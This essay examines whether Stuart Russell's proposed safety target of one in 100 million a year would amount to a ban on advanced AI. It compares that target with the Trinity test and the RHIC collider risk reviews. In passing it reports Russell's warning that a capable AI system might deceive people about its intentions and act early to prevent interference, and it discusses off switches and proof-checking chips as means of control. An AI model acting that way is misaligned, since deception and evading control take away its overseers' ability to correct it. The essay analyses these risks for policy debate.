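# Would a numerical safety target that AI cannot meet amount to a ban on developing it?

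## The demand, the charge and the reply

A numerical safety target sets a maximum probability for a given harm per unit of time or use, such as one in 100 million a year. Nuclear and aviation regulators use such targets. Some AI researchers want governments to set one for the most capable AI systems, because people who build these systems have warned that the systems could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction.

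The demand is that a company show, before it builds or releases an AI system, that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below a very small number. This appeals to people because some people inside AI companies put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and almost nobody would accept that much risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out. Axios added that inside a lab the 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, which makes it a poor substitute for a measurement.

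Critics charge that nobody knows how to show that an AI system meets such a target, so the rule would stop AI development however it was worded. They add that aviation and medicine passed no such test before people first used them.

Proponents reply that a halt is the right result until a developer can show that its AI meets the target. They argue that a company should not develop a product if it cannot tell whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in a billion.

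### What the number measures

A numerical safety target has to specify the harm whose probability it limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows an international safety standard in defining risk as the combination of the probability of harm to people and its severity. It places the choice of how much risk to accept at the planning stage, before any measurement. The harm is easy to name for aircraft. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Handelsblatt (2026) that a plane should not touch the ground unless somebody wants it to. AI systems have countless uses and can do damage in as many ways. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a US Senate forum, Russell (2023) conceded that "safe" is still too general and ill-defined a requirement, and instead gave a short list of acts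 that no system may commit, such as replicating itself or breaking into other computers. He calls these prohibitions necessary but not sufficient for safety.

The unit matters as much as the number. Russell's own figure is close to a one in 100 million chance per year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. Aviation engineers measure risk per flight hour, which is one aircraft flying for one hour. Nuclear engineers measure it per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year, so 50 reactors running for two years make 100 reactor-years.

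Suppose a machine runs day and night, with a one in 100 million chance of a fatal failure each hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so its yearly risk is about one in 11,400. A limit of one in 100 million is therefore almost nine thousand times laxer if it applies per hour rather than per year. A thousand such machines would together produce a fatal failure about every 11 years.

Proposals for AI do not always state the unit. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators set a threshold for each category of AI risk, and offers one in 100,000 as an example for biological weapons made with AI's help. It gives no time period for this example, though one in 100,000 every year is a much larger risk than one in 100,000 once. The paper also warns in a footnote about an American reactor standard of 0.1%, which is easy to misread as a one-in-1,000 chance of a fatal accident but means 0.1% of certain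 other risks that Americans already face.

### Meeting a target and showing it

A system meets a safety target if its true risk is below the number, but its maker can show this only with evidence that others can check. A batch of parachutes may be excellent long before anyone has tested enough of them to prove it, and a faulty batch may pass a short test. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that lawmakers in the United States and Europe overlook this difference when they regulate AI. They say these lawmakers wrongly presume that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) can show that an AI system is safe, as a crash test can for a car.

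When the evidence cannot settle how risky a system is, the burden of proof determines who loses. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes drug approval as its model. A drug company must do the research, report the risks and wait for approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, which does not rely on auditors to discover that a drug is dangerous. Mistakes occur whoever carries the burden. A developer who carries it may have to withhold a harmless system because it cannot prove the system harmless. If the regulator carries it, a dangerous system may go on sale because no official could prove the danger in time.

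A smaller target needs more evidence. According to the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded fellow surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming zero mortality in their series of operations.

If a surgeon has performed a new operation 100 times without losing a patient, the rule puts the upper limit on the death rate at 3%. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of 100 survivals in a row is 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance is more than a third. The surgeon's record is therefore decent evidence against a rate above 3%, but very little evidence against a rate of 1%.

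The general formula is derived the same way. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The approximation is good once n passes 30. By the same formula, showing by trial alone that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without failure, and showing that it is below one in 100 million a year takes some 300 million years without failure.

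The rule can overstate or understate a system's safety. It assumes that the next trial will resemble the earlier ones, so a spotless record for one AI model is weak evidence about a more capable successor. It also ignores everything known about a system except the number of trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, recommends including that knowledge in the estimate because "it is better to be candid than conservative." For example, an engineer who knows how often each pump and valve fails can estimate the risk of a plant that has never had an accident.

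This only works if the engineer understands the machine. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's warning, about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, that a danger that has not caused a catastrophe before may still cause one next time unless people understand it completely.

### Isolated demands for rigor

Critics who say that aviation and medicine faced looser standards are objecting to unfairness. They often speak of an "isolated demand for rigor", a standard of evidence that someone applies to one disputed thing but not to comparable things. The phrase comes from Scott Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), a blog essay about argument in general.

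Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who held that nobody can step in the same river twice, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the rancher has no claim to the cow. But when he deposits the proceeds at the bank, he expects the banker to recognize him on his next visit. Even if the philosophy is sound, Alexander objects to applying it only to other people's property.

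Another character in the essay, a "Science Czar," is closer to a regulator. When economists bring him a study that favors the minimum wage, he says its test of statistical significance is too loose. They return with a stricter study, which he rejects because it shows only a correlation. They then run a randomized trial across every country in the world, and he worries about unpublished results. Each objection is reasonable, and Alexander sympathizes a good deal with the first. But when six restaurants in Ohio show a faint, statistically insignificant trend in the other direction, the czar declares the question settled. Alexander's test is whether a person would apply the same standard to everything else; someone who would may be impractical but is not cheating.

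The test requires comparing AI with other dangerous technologies. The charge of unfairness succeeds if regulators accepted much weaker evidence for comparable technologies at a comparable stage, unless AI differs from them in a way that justifies asking more. The stage matters because standards rise over time. At a 2024 conference, Russell cited the airworthiness certificate that an aircraft needs before sale and the clinical trials required for a medicine. ITU's *AI Governance Day* also records the remark that medicines did not use to be safe, so today's rules for medicines are a poor guide to what was required of the first ones.

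Whether the target is fair is also separate from whether it amounts to a ban. It could stop AI development completely and still be fair if governments would stop anything else that posed the same danger on the same evidence.

An argument against requiring proof in advance points to one difference that might justify asking more of AI. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* reduces the requirement to "Never do anything for the first time" and draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose 1988 book *Searching for Safety* attacked the idea of trial without error. Wildavsky wrote that people who must know how an action will turn out before they take it can do nothing at all, and that a society that tries fewer new things keeps its old hazards for longer. Reason describes a duty to prove that a product will never harm anyone, which is stricter than a numerical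 target because a target permits some risk. But a small enough risk is about as hard to prove as zero risk, so Wildavsky's objection applies to such a target too.

It depends, though, on people surviving the errors. After an airliner crashes, investigators study the wreckage and engineers change the next design, but nobody could do the same after human extinction.

### Bans and halts

An outright ban forbids something by name. A de facto ban sets a condition that nobody covered by it can meet, without forbidding anything by name. A conditional halt stops an activity until somebody meets a stated condition.

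In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. When Handelsblatt asked Russell about an open letter with the same conditions, he said it was not meant as a demand for a ban. The statement's use of the word "prohibition" gives readers some basis for calling it a ban, but the prohibition could be lifted if both conditions were met. Neither condition contains a number, and engineers cannot meet the second by themselves because it depends on the public's consent.

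A rule that sets a safety target no developer can meet today is, for now, a de facto ban. It is also a conditional halt, which can end only if research makes the target achievable. Some critics expect that a regulator who does not want to stop the industry would instead accept a safety file of several thousand pages, or proof of some narrow trait with little bearing on catastrophe. The rule would then stop only the companies that cannot afford a compliance department.

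The answer also depends on which activity the rule covers. In his 2023 statement, Russell asks developers to demonstrate safety before release, which would leave a company free to build and test a system on its own premises. *Affirmative safety* would apply the requirement to development as well.

A rule can also ban one way of building a technology without banning the technology itself. Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning, in which engineers adjust billions of numbers inside a network until it performs well, without understanding how the result works. *Affirmative safety* discusses an alternative, "safe-by-design" systems, which would have mathematical guarantees about their behavior. It suggests that governments might permit models above a certain level of capability only if they are built this way. Such a rule would end deep learning above that level but leave AI itself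 legal. However, researchers have not yet found a safe-by-design method that can produce very powerful systems, and until they do, the rule would stop those systems altogether.

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the press release for the 2025 statement, instead distinguishes between kinds of product. It welcomes AI tools that help solve pressing problems and opposes superintelligence.

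### Five questions for each case

The same questions apply to every case, from the first atomic test to the AI bills of 2026. What number, if any, did somebody demand? Did they set it before anyone used the technology, or after years of accidents had produced data? Could the technology's makers show that they met the number, and with what evidence? If they could not, did work stop, did the authorities relax the number or the deadline, did industry invent a way to comply, or did everyone carry on regardless? Could people have recovered from the harm they feared?

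## Russell's target of one in 100 million a year

Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI and researches how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. In 2023 he was asking governments to demand proof of safety, but he had not yet proposed a numerical target.

In July of that year, Russell told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that governments regulate nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches with reasonable success. Providers must show that these products meet specified safety criteria before selling them. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote.

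Russell conceded that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the AI systems that endanger human existence. Regulators could not require an approved design, as they can for nuclear plants, because no such design existed for AI. Developers' main safety methods involved training a model on ratings of its answers, given by people or by the model itself. He compared these methods to a reactor that leaks radioactivity continuously and explodes frequently. In the meantime, he proposed licenses for developers, a register of systems, and an off switch that would work on a system and all its copies.

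A year later, in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to other safety researchers, Russell (2024) asked companies for "high confidence statements" about what their systems will not do. He wanted AI to become more like aviation and nuclear power and less like "avant-garde cookery theater." He argued that engineers should design a system so that its safety follows from its construction. At present, he said, they try to make a finished machine safe, as if it had arrived in an alien spaceship.

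Russell also sits on the panel that grades AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) notes that the institute is a campaigner and that several panelists share Russell's concerns, so the grades are not neutral. When the first edition appeared, Russell said that none of the companies' safety work provided a quantitative guarantee and that the current way of building AI might never support one, "in which case it's really a dead end" (Hardin, 2024, *AI Safety Index Released*). The following summer he called for a "fundamental rethink" of AI safety, again without giving a figure (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*).

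In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), Russell asked for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million. He repeated the figure in a January 2026 webinar of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, of which he is president. He said there that the limit should vary with the harm, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). People might tolerate an AI system that impersonates a human once a month, but for extinction he suggested a limit of one in 100 million a year. NDTV reported that at an AI summit in India he asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

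### From a meltdown to extinction

Russell derived the number in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, a late 2025 interview with the journalist Damian Whitworth. He reasoned that if people accept a one in ten million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, they should accept only a one in 100 million to one in a billion chance of extinction.

Russell assumes the meltdown figure ("if we think"), and regulators' actual targets vary with the country and the kind of accident they count. How much stricter the limit should be for extinction is also a judgment. Russell makes it 10 to 100 times stricter because extinction is worse, but extinction is far more than 100 times worse than a meltdown. If a meltdown would kill 10,000 people and has a one in ten million chance of happening each year, it causes an average of one death every thousand years. To hold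 extinction to the same average, with eight billion people alive, the limit would have to be about one in eight trillion a year. At Russell's limit of one in 100 million, the average is 80 deaths a year, so his target is lenient by this measure.

Russell has not always described the target in the same way. In the Index he called one in 100 million "in line with nuclear reactor requirements," but the reactor figure he gave Whitworth was ten times laxer. The target also applies to different harms: losing control of AI in the Index, and extinction in the interview and the webinar. People might lose control of an AI system and survive, so the same number is stricter when it applies to loss of control. A law would have to specify which harm it meant. The choice matters less for the argument about a ban, because the risk estimates that Russell compares with the target are at least 100,000 times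 higher.

### The gap between the target and the estimates

Whitworth lists estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity from people who run AI companies: 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk of xAI, and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Russell concluded that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow."

Dividing 10% by one in 100 million gives ten million, which is well above his range. The difference arises because Russell's target is a yearly risk, while the executives' figures, as Whitworth gives them, cover no stated number of years. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, and over a century it is about 0.1% a year. The table shows how many times each estimate exceeds Russell's target, depending on the period.

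| Estimate | If it covers one year | If it covers 10 years | If it covers 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Pichai) | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 20% (Musk) | 20 million | 2.2 million | 220,000 |
| 25% (Amodei) | 25 million | 2.8 million | 290,000 |

Russell's range fits a 10% chance spread over between a decade and a century. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. That works out at just over 1% a year, or about a million times the target.

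All of these figures are opinions, and an executive could close the gap just by giving a lower estimate. Russell similarly complains in the Index that the companies "can neither justify nor improve those numbers." The gap is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, but better evidence that the companies cannot claim to meet the target, since their own leaders do not believe they meet it. Even if Hubinger overstates the danger by a factor of a thousand, the risk would still be a thousand times the target.

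Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill others than about extinction. A limit on extinction risk would do little to prevent that, which is a reason for Russell's separate limits for different harms.

### Why a record of safe operation cannot show it

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million years without a catastrophe. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old. If the first humans had switched on an advanced AI and no catastrophe had followed, that record would show only that the yearly risk was below about one in 100,000. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years ago, and the absence of a catastrophic loss of control since then rules out, at the same confidence level, only a yearly risk above about 53%. That figure comes from the full formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/4), because the shortcut 3/n, where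 n is the number of years, is inaccurate for so short a period.

Nuclear engineers collect experience faster by counting many reactors at once. A company could not do the same by running 300 million copies of its model for a year, because the copies share the model's flaws and so are not independent trials. The target also has to cover all the copies combined, rather than each one separately. If each copy had a one in 100 million chance of causing extinction each year, a million copies would together have a chance of about 1%. Because there is also only one human species, each year adds one trial.

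Even this trial is a poor one. Unlike earthquakes, which hit strong and weak buildings alike, malicious users search for the inputs that make an AI system misbehave, a difficulty that came up in the January webinar. A record of ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of what they will find. Extinction, unlike a plane crash, would also leave nobody to record it, so anyone able to check the record will find no extinction in it, however high the risk was.

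Developers would therefore need evidence about how the system works, such as the part failure rates that engineers combine to assess an industrial plant. In his 2023 testimony, Russell recalled that AI researchers used to work similarly, dividing a problem into components and describing each one mathematically, and that they could usually predict whether a design change would help. Deep learning replaced this approach, and developers who cannot identify a system's parts have no failure rates to combine.

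### Whether the demand amounts to a ban

Critics who call the demand a ban start from this same fact. They accept that requiring developers to prove safety would make sense if engineers knew that some kinds of model were safe, because developers would then have to show that they had used one of those kinds. Without that knowledge, careful and reckless developers both fail the test, so the rule gives neither a reason to make any change except to stop.

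Some supporters of the rule reply that placing the burden of proof on developers differs from banning development. For large models, the two policies will have different effects only once someone can prove that such a model meets the target.

Russell does not dispute the critics' premise. He said himself in 2024 that guarantees did not seem possible for "giant black boxes trained on unimaginably vast quantities of data." Critics see this as a defect in the rule, but Russell sees it as a defect in the product. In his 2024 talk he summed up the companies' position as a warning that they could not comply with any rule requiring a high-confidence statement about safety, and that China would then take over the world. He answered that this was not the human race's problem, since the companies had chosen a technology about which nobody can make such statements.

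Russell returned to this point in the January 2026 webinar, saying that companies tell governments they do not know how to meet any risk requirement and conclude that governments are not allowed to impose one. Stellar Moments quotes his reply that this argument "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations," or for medicines, buildings and airplanes.

This argument is hard to answer on grounds of fairness, since no regulator would license a reactor whose builder could not estimate the chance of a meltdown. But it does not rebut the objection that the rule would stop the industry. A regulator who rejects one reactor builder can license another, and the public still gets electricity, whereas if no developer of large models can comply, there is no other developer to license.

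Russell's answer about China is also incomplete. He told Whitworth that Chinese companies must submit their systems to rigorous government testing, so American companies are wrong to describe China as unregulated. But government testing is a much weaker requirement than proof that the risk is no more than one in 100 million a year. A Chinese company could pass the tests and carry on while an American company under Russell's rule had to stop. This is a reason to apply the target internationally, and in 2023 Russell called for an international body to coordinate regulation.

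Russell believes the heads of the AI companies would welcome a rule that bound them all. Each of them "wants to disarm," he said, according to Fortune (2026), but a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors and its chief executive would lose his job. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind want to stop if everyone else does. This is Russell's account, and it may be stronger than what they would sign. According to Franzen, Amodei's public essay of September 2026 called for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the most advanced AI, which could mean slowing down without stopping.

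The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their systems approached certain danger levels. Russell commented that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." The Index recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. This is a smaller request than Russell's, because a company can adopt a number without proving that its systems meet it.

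How much the target would stop also depends on which systems it covers. In 2023, when some people described an open letter calling for a pause as a ban on AI research, Russell told the World Economic Forum that it sought only to halt work on more powerful models while regulation caught up. Models already in use would have remained available. His remark to Whitworth that "our AI systems" are too dangerous to allow seems broader, although the executives' estimates concern what AI may do in the future. If a rule applied the target to existing products, they would have to come off the market unless their makers could prove them too weak to cause a catastrophe.

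Enforcement could make the rule even stricter. Russell wants computers that run only software shown to be safe. Each program would carry a mathematical proof that it is safe, and the chip would check the proof before running the program. He suggested in 2023 that early versions might check only for the digital signature of an authorized producer. An official who hands out signatures could be lenient and approve a model based on a long safety file, but a chip that checks proofs would block any large model for which nobody can write one.

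Russell was still promoting such locks in November 2026. He told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that manufacturers could build them into chips, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). He worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

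### The airline that bred giant birds

Russell illustrates his position with an alternative history of aviation. Soon after the Wright brothers' first flight, the industry gives up on machines and breeds larger and larger birds. Once the wingspans reach 150 to 200 feet, the birds can carry passengers, and the breeders ask the Federal Aviation Administration to certify them. The agency refuses, because in every test the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. It tells the breeders to come back when they can prove the birds are very probably safe. The breeders lobby Congress instead, and Congress abolishes the rules. In the version Russell told in January 2026, the breeders say they cannot give any guarantees because they do not know how the birds work.

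Russell argues that a government could rule out today's method of building AI without ruling out AI. He said in the webinar that training "a giant black box with 10 trillion parameters" (the numbers that training adjusts) may not be feasible, because it does not support the guarantees that people require. He thinks engineers can make AI both superintelligent and safe by following what he described to Whitworth as a "long, narrow, difficult technology path", which the industry is not following. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares see no such path in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

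Russell has several candidates for a safer kind of AI. One is a machine that is uncertain about what people want, and so has a reason to let them switch it off. Another is a system made of components that engineers can analyze one by one. In 2024 he also described "formal oracles," which only choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument. They could report only what follows from the information they receive, so they could not lie. He said formal oracles might be a third option if the world ever had to choose between shutting down AI and "driving off the cliff."

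The story makes Russell's case look easier than it is. Its listeners know that airplanes work and that the breeders could have built them. Nobody has yet built an alternative of the kind Russell proposes that can replace a large language model. He admitted in the same talk that he could not tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy a safer machine, which was "still some distance away." Until one exists, refusing to certify large language models would leave people without a substitute. The agency in the story also had terrible test results to go on, whereas Russell would refuse certification even if no test had gone wrong, because the developer cannot put a number on the risk.

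Giving up the current method would also sacrifice more now, because the models have become more capable. When Russell spoke to Whitworth in late 2025, he thought large language models might have reached a plateau, in which case a rule against them would sacrifice little. A year later he warned ERR that open-weight models could become powerful enough within a year to pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people. Greater capability therefore makes the danger more urgent even as it increases what a halt would give up.

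### Trial without error

In Reason, Ronald Bailey makes a different argument against requiring proof of safety in advance. He criticizes a Hawaii bill that would have created a state office to decide when companies could offer new AI tools to consumers. The bill required developers to supply "affirmative proof of safety" and called for regulating substantial risks even where the evidence for them was speculative. Bailey objects that any technology, from fire to solar power, can hurt somebody. He cites Aaron Wildavsky's point that people make things safer through repeated trials. If the law forbids those trials for AI, Bailey expects people to wait longer for new medicines, self-driving cars and safer materials.

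Wildavsky makes a claim about learning and another about cost, and extinction affects them differently. The first fails because nobody can learn from extinction. Russell compares advanced AI to a plane that carries all of humanity, takes off and never lands. He told Whitworth that it "has to work perfectly for ever" without anyone having tested it before.

If a government halts AI, people will die of diseases that a more capable AI might have cured, whether or not that AI could also have killed everyone. The government has to weigh those deaths against the risk it avoids, and a target taken from nuclear power doesn't account for them.

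A defender of Wildavsky could reply that AI will fail in small ways before it fails in a large one, so people can learn from the small failures. One chief executive similarly told Russell that governments will not regulate AI until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that such a disaster is the best outcome available. This is trial and error in which people learn only from a disaster, and it works only if a survivable disaster comes before an unsurvivable one. But Russell said in his 2023 testimony that a sufficiently intelligent system may deceive people about its intentions and act early to prevent them from interfering. Its small failures might therefore never appear.

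Most AI is far less dangerous than this. A chess program can only choose moves, and requiring years of proof before anyone could sell one would be the mistake Wildavsky described. His argument applies only to AI systems whose errors people can survive, and Russell conceded in 2023 that nobody knows how to write a rule that separates these from the rest. This is a more serious problem for the target than the size of the number, because a regulator who draws the line in the wrong place will either delay harmless products or risk approving a system whose errors people could not survive.

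Russell and his opponents disagree less about ordinary harms than they seem to. Bailey quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, who wants the law to treat new algorithms as innocent until proven guilty and to rely on actual evidence of harm. Bailey adds that product liability law already covers most uses of AI. Russell also argued for liability in the January webinar, saying that companies facing lawsuits would need insurance and that insurers would insist on safety measures. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and extinction would leave nobody to receive them, so any action against that risk has to come in advance.

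Russell is at least consistent in principle, because he asks of AI what he believes governments already ask of reactors, medicines, buildings and airplanes. But these are mature industries, and their regulators can draw on decades of accidents and test results. To judge fairly whether he is making an isolated demand for rigor, we have to compare AI with these industries before anyone had that experience, when the people in charge had to decide whether to go ahead on calculation alone.

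## The first atomic test and particle colliders

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley, California, whether an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb made the air around it hot enough for fusion, and the fusion then heated the next layer of air, the reaction could spread around the world.

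Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the laboratory that built the bomb, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated that ignition was "incredibly unlikely," as he recalled in the interview that Horgan published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

The calculation compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which electrons in the air lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. But according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), physicists could not yet rule out ignition because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

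Emil Konopinski studied the problem further at Los Alamos before Trinity, the first atomic test, in July 1945. The following year he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report. They used worst-case assumptions in place of the missing measurement. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that collided would fuse, although their electric charges normally keep them apart. Even then, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it.

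The three physicists called the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the "safety factor." It shrank as the temperature rose, but no bomb then under consideration could reach the dangerous temperatures. According to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters, and even then a further kind of energy loss would stop the reaction. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion rate and found it lower than the report's worst case.

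### Compton's "three in a million"

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck reported that Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of global catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. If this is accurate, Compton set a numerical safety target for human extinction before anyone had used the technology. The target was lenient. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. It is also 300 times the risk that Russell would allow in a year, though Compton's figure was for a single test.

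The 1946 report gives no such probability, and the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in it from which to derive one. The report's conclusion mentions a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, but it gives no number for this and recommends further work.

Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that many of Compton's remarks in the interview repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. But Kent points out that Compton apparently never corrected the article, although it portrayed him as having gambled with humanity's future. When Kent asked about it in 2000,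 Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head." That is plausible, because Bethe had told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations.

Bethe may have grown more certain over time. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely," Time reported. At the test site, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world, which at first displeased the general in charge, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021).

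Whatever Compton said, the bomb's builders judged their own calculations in secret during the war, without showing outsiders that the bomb was safe. The 1946 report remained classified until the 1970s.

### How cosmic rays supply a bound

The next experiments to raise the question were debated publicly. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The physicist Frank Wilczek discussed a possible disaster in print and called it "not plausible," but the press took up the story, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts.

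The disaster Wilczek described involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a kind of particle that ordinary nuclei lack. A strangelet of the wrong type might convert every nucleus it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Another fear was that empty space is not in its most stable state, and that a violent enough collision could trigger a collapse that spread through the universe at the speed of light.

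Brookhaven commissioned a review from four physicists, including Wilczek. They could use evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with one another and with planets for billions of years. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, cite an estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing RHIC's collisions by the number that have already occurred gives a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ that RHIC would trigger the collapse of empty space. The rule of three would triple this, which hardly matters for so small a number.

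Strangelets are harder to rule out this way. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on its surface some 10²⁸ times at energies that older accelerators reach. But Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that the Moon's survival alone does not rule out a risk of about one in a thousand over five years of running RHIC. The comparison is also inexact, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move so fast that it would probably break up before it stopped, while one made by two beams colliding head-on could be almost at rest.

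Dar and his colleagues therefore considered collisions between pairs of cosmic rays in open space, which can also leave a strangelet moving slowly. The strangelet would eventually drift into a newly forming star and convert the star in an explosion resembling a supernova. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, such strangelets must be very rare or nonexistent. This gave an upper bound on the risk of one in 50 million for the whole ten-year run.

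Even this bound could fail if strangelets decay after a short time, because they would disappear before reaching a star but might still last long enough to do damage on Earth. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged this and relied mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last, the collider to be able to make them, and the lumps to carry a negative charge. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely, and all four could hold only if several independent theoretical arguments were wrong at once.

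### Kent's objection

In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven physicists said that even a bound as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error." After Kent criticized this, they removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorized the experiment, relying partly on the original version.

Kent multiplied each bound by the world's population, then about six billion, to find the average number of deaths it allowed. The table shows his results beside Compton's reported limit.

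| Source | What the figure covers | Chance of catastrophe | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton, according to Buck | One atomic test | 3 in a million | About 7,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | Ten years of RHIC | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | Ten years of RHIC | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Kent's proposed limit | One year | Well below 1 in 10¹⁵ | Well below 6 in a million |

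Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, whatever physicists might learn. Since most people dislike gambling with lives, he reasoned, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people. Alvaro de Rujula, one of the physicists behind the 120 figure, called multiplying the risk by the world's population "absurd."

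Kent derived his own limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which did not accept a yearly chance above one in a million of an accident that would typically kill about five people. Killing everyone on Earth would cause roughly a billion times as many deaths, so a consistent policy would require a chance roughly a billion times smaller. This limit, about one in 10¹⁵ a year, is ten million times stricter than Russell's target. If future generations count too, Kent's limit falls to one in 10²².

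The figures for RHIC are upper bounds, and Kent stressed that they are all compatible with a true risk of zero. He criticized the claim that these bounds alone were reassuring. In a note added in 2015, he pointed out that the bounds based on the Moon's survival were also optimistic. They use a rate of strangelet production at which the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against that rate. Bounds with 95% confidence would be three times higher.

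Like Russell's critics today, some of the people who discussed the paper with Kent objected that a limit this strict would end collider experiments and much else. "Maybe," Kent replied, "but I would be cautious about accepting this sort of defeatism." He thought that more theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds for RHIC. He accepted that some experiments might have to wait or never take place, and that governments would have to reconsider the policy if they could not apply it consistently. Brookhaven ran RHIC without meeting Kent's limit, so nobody learned how long meeting it would have delayed the experiments.

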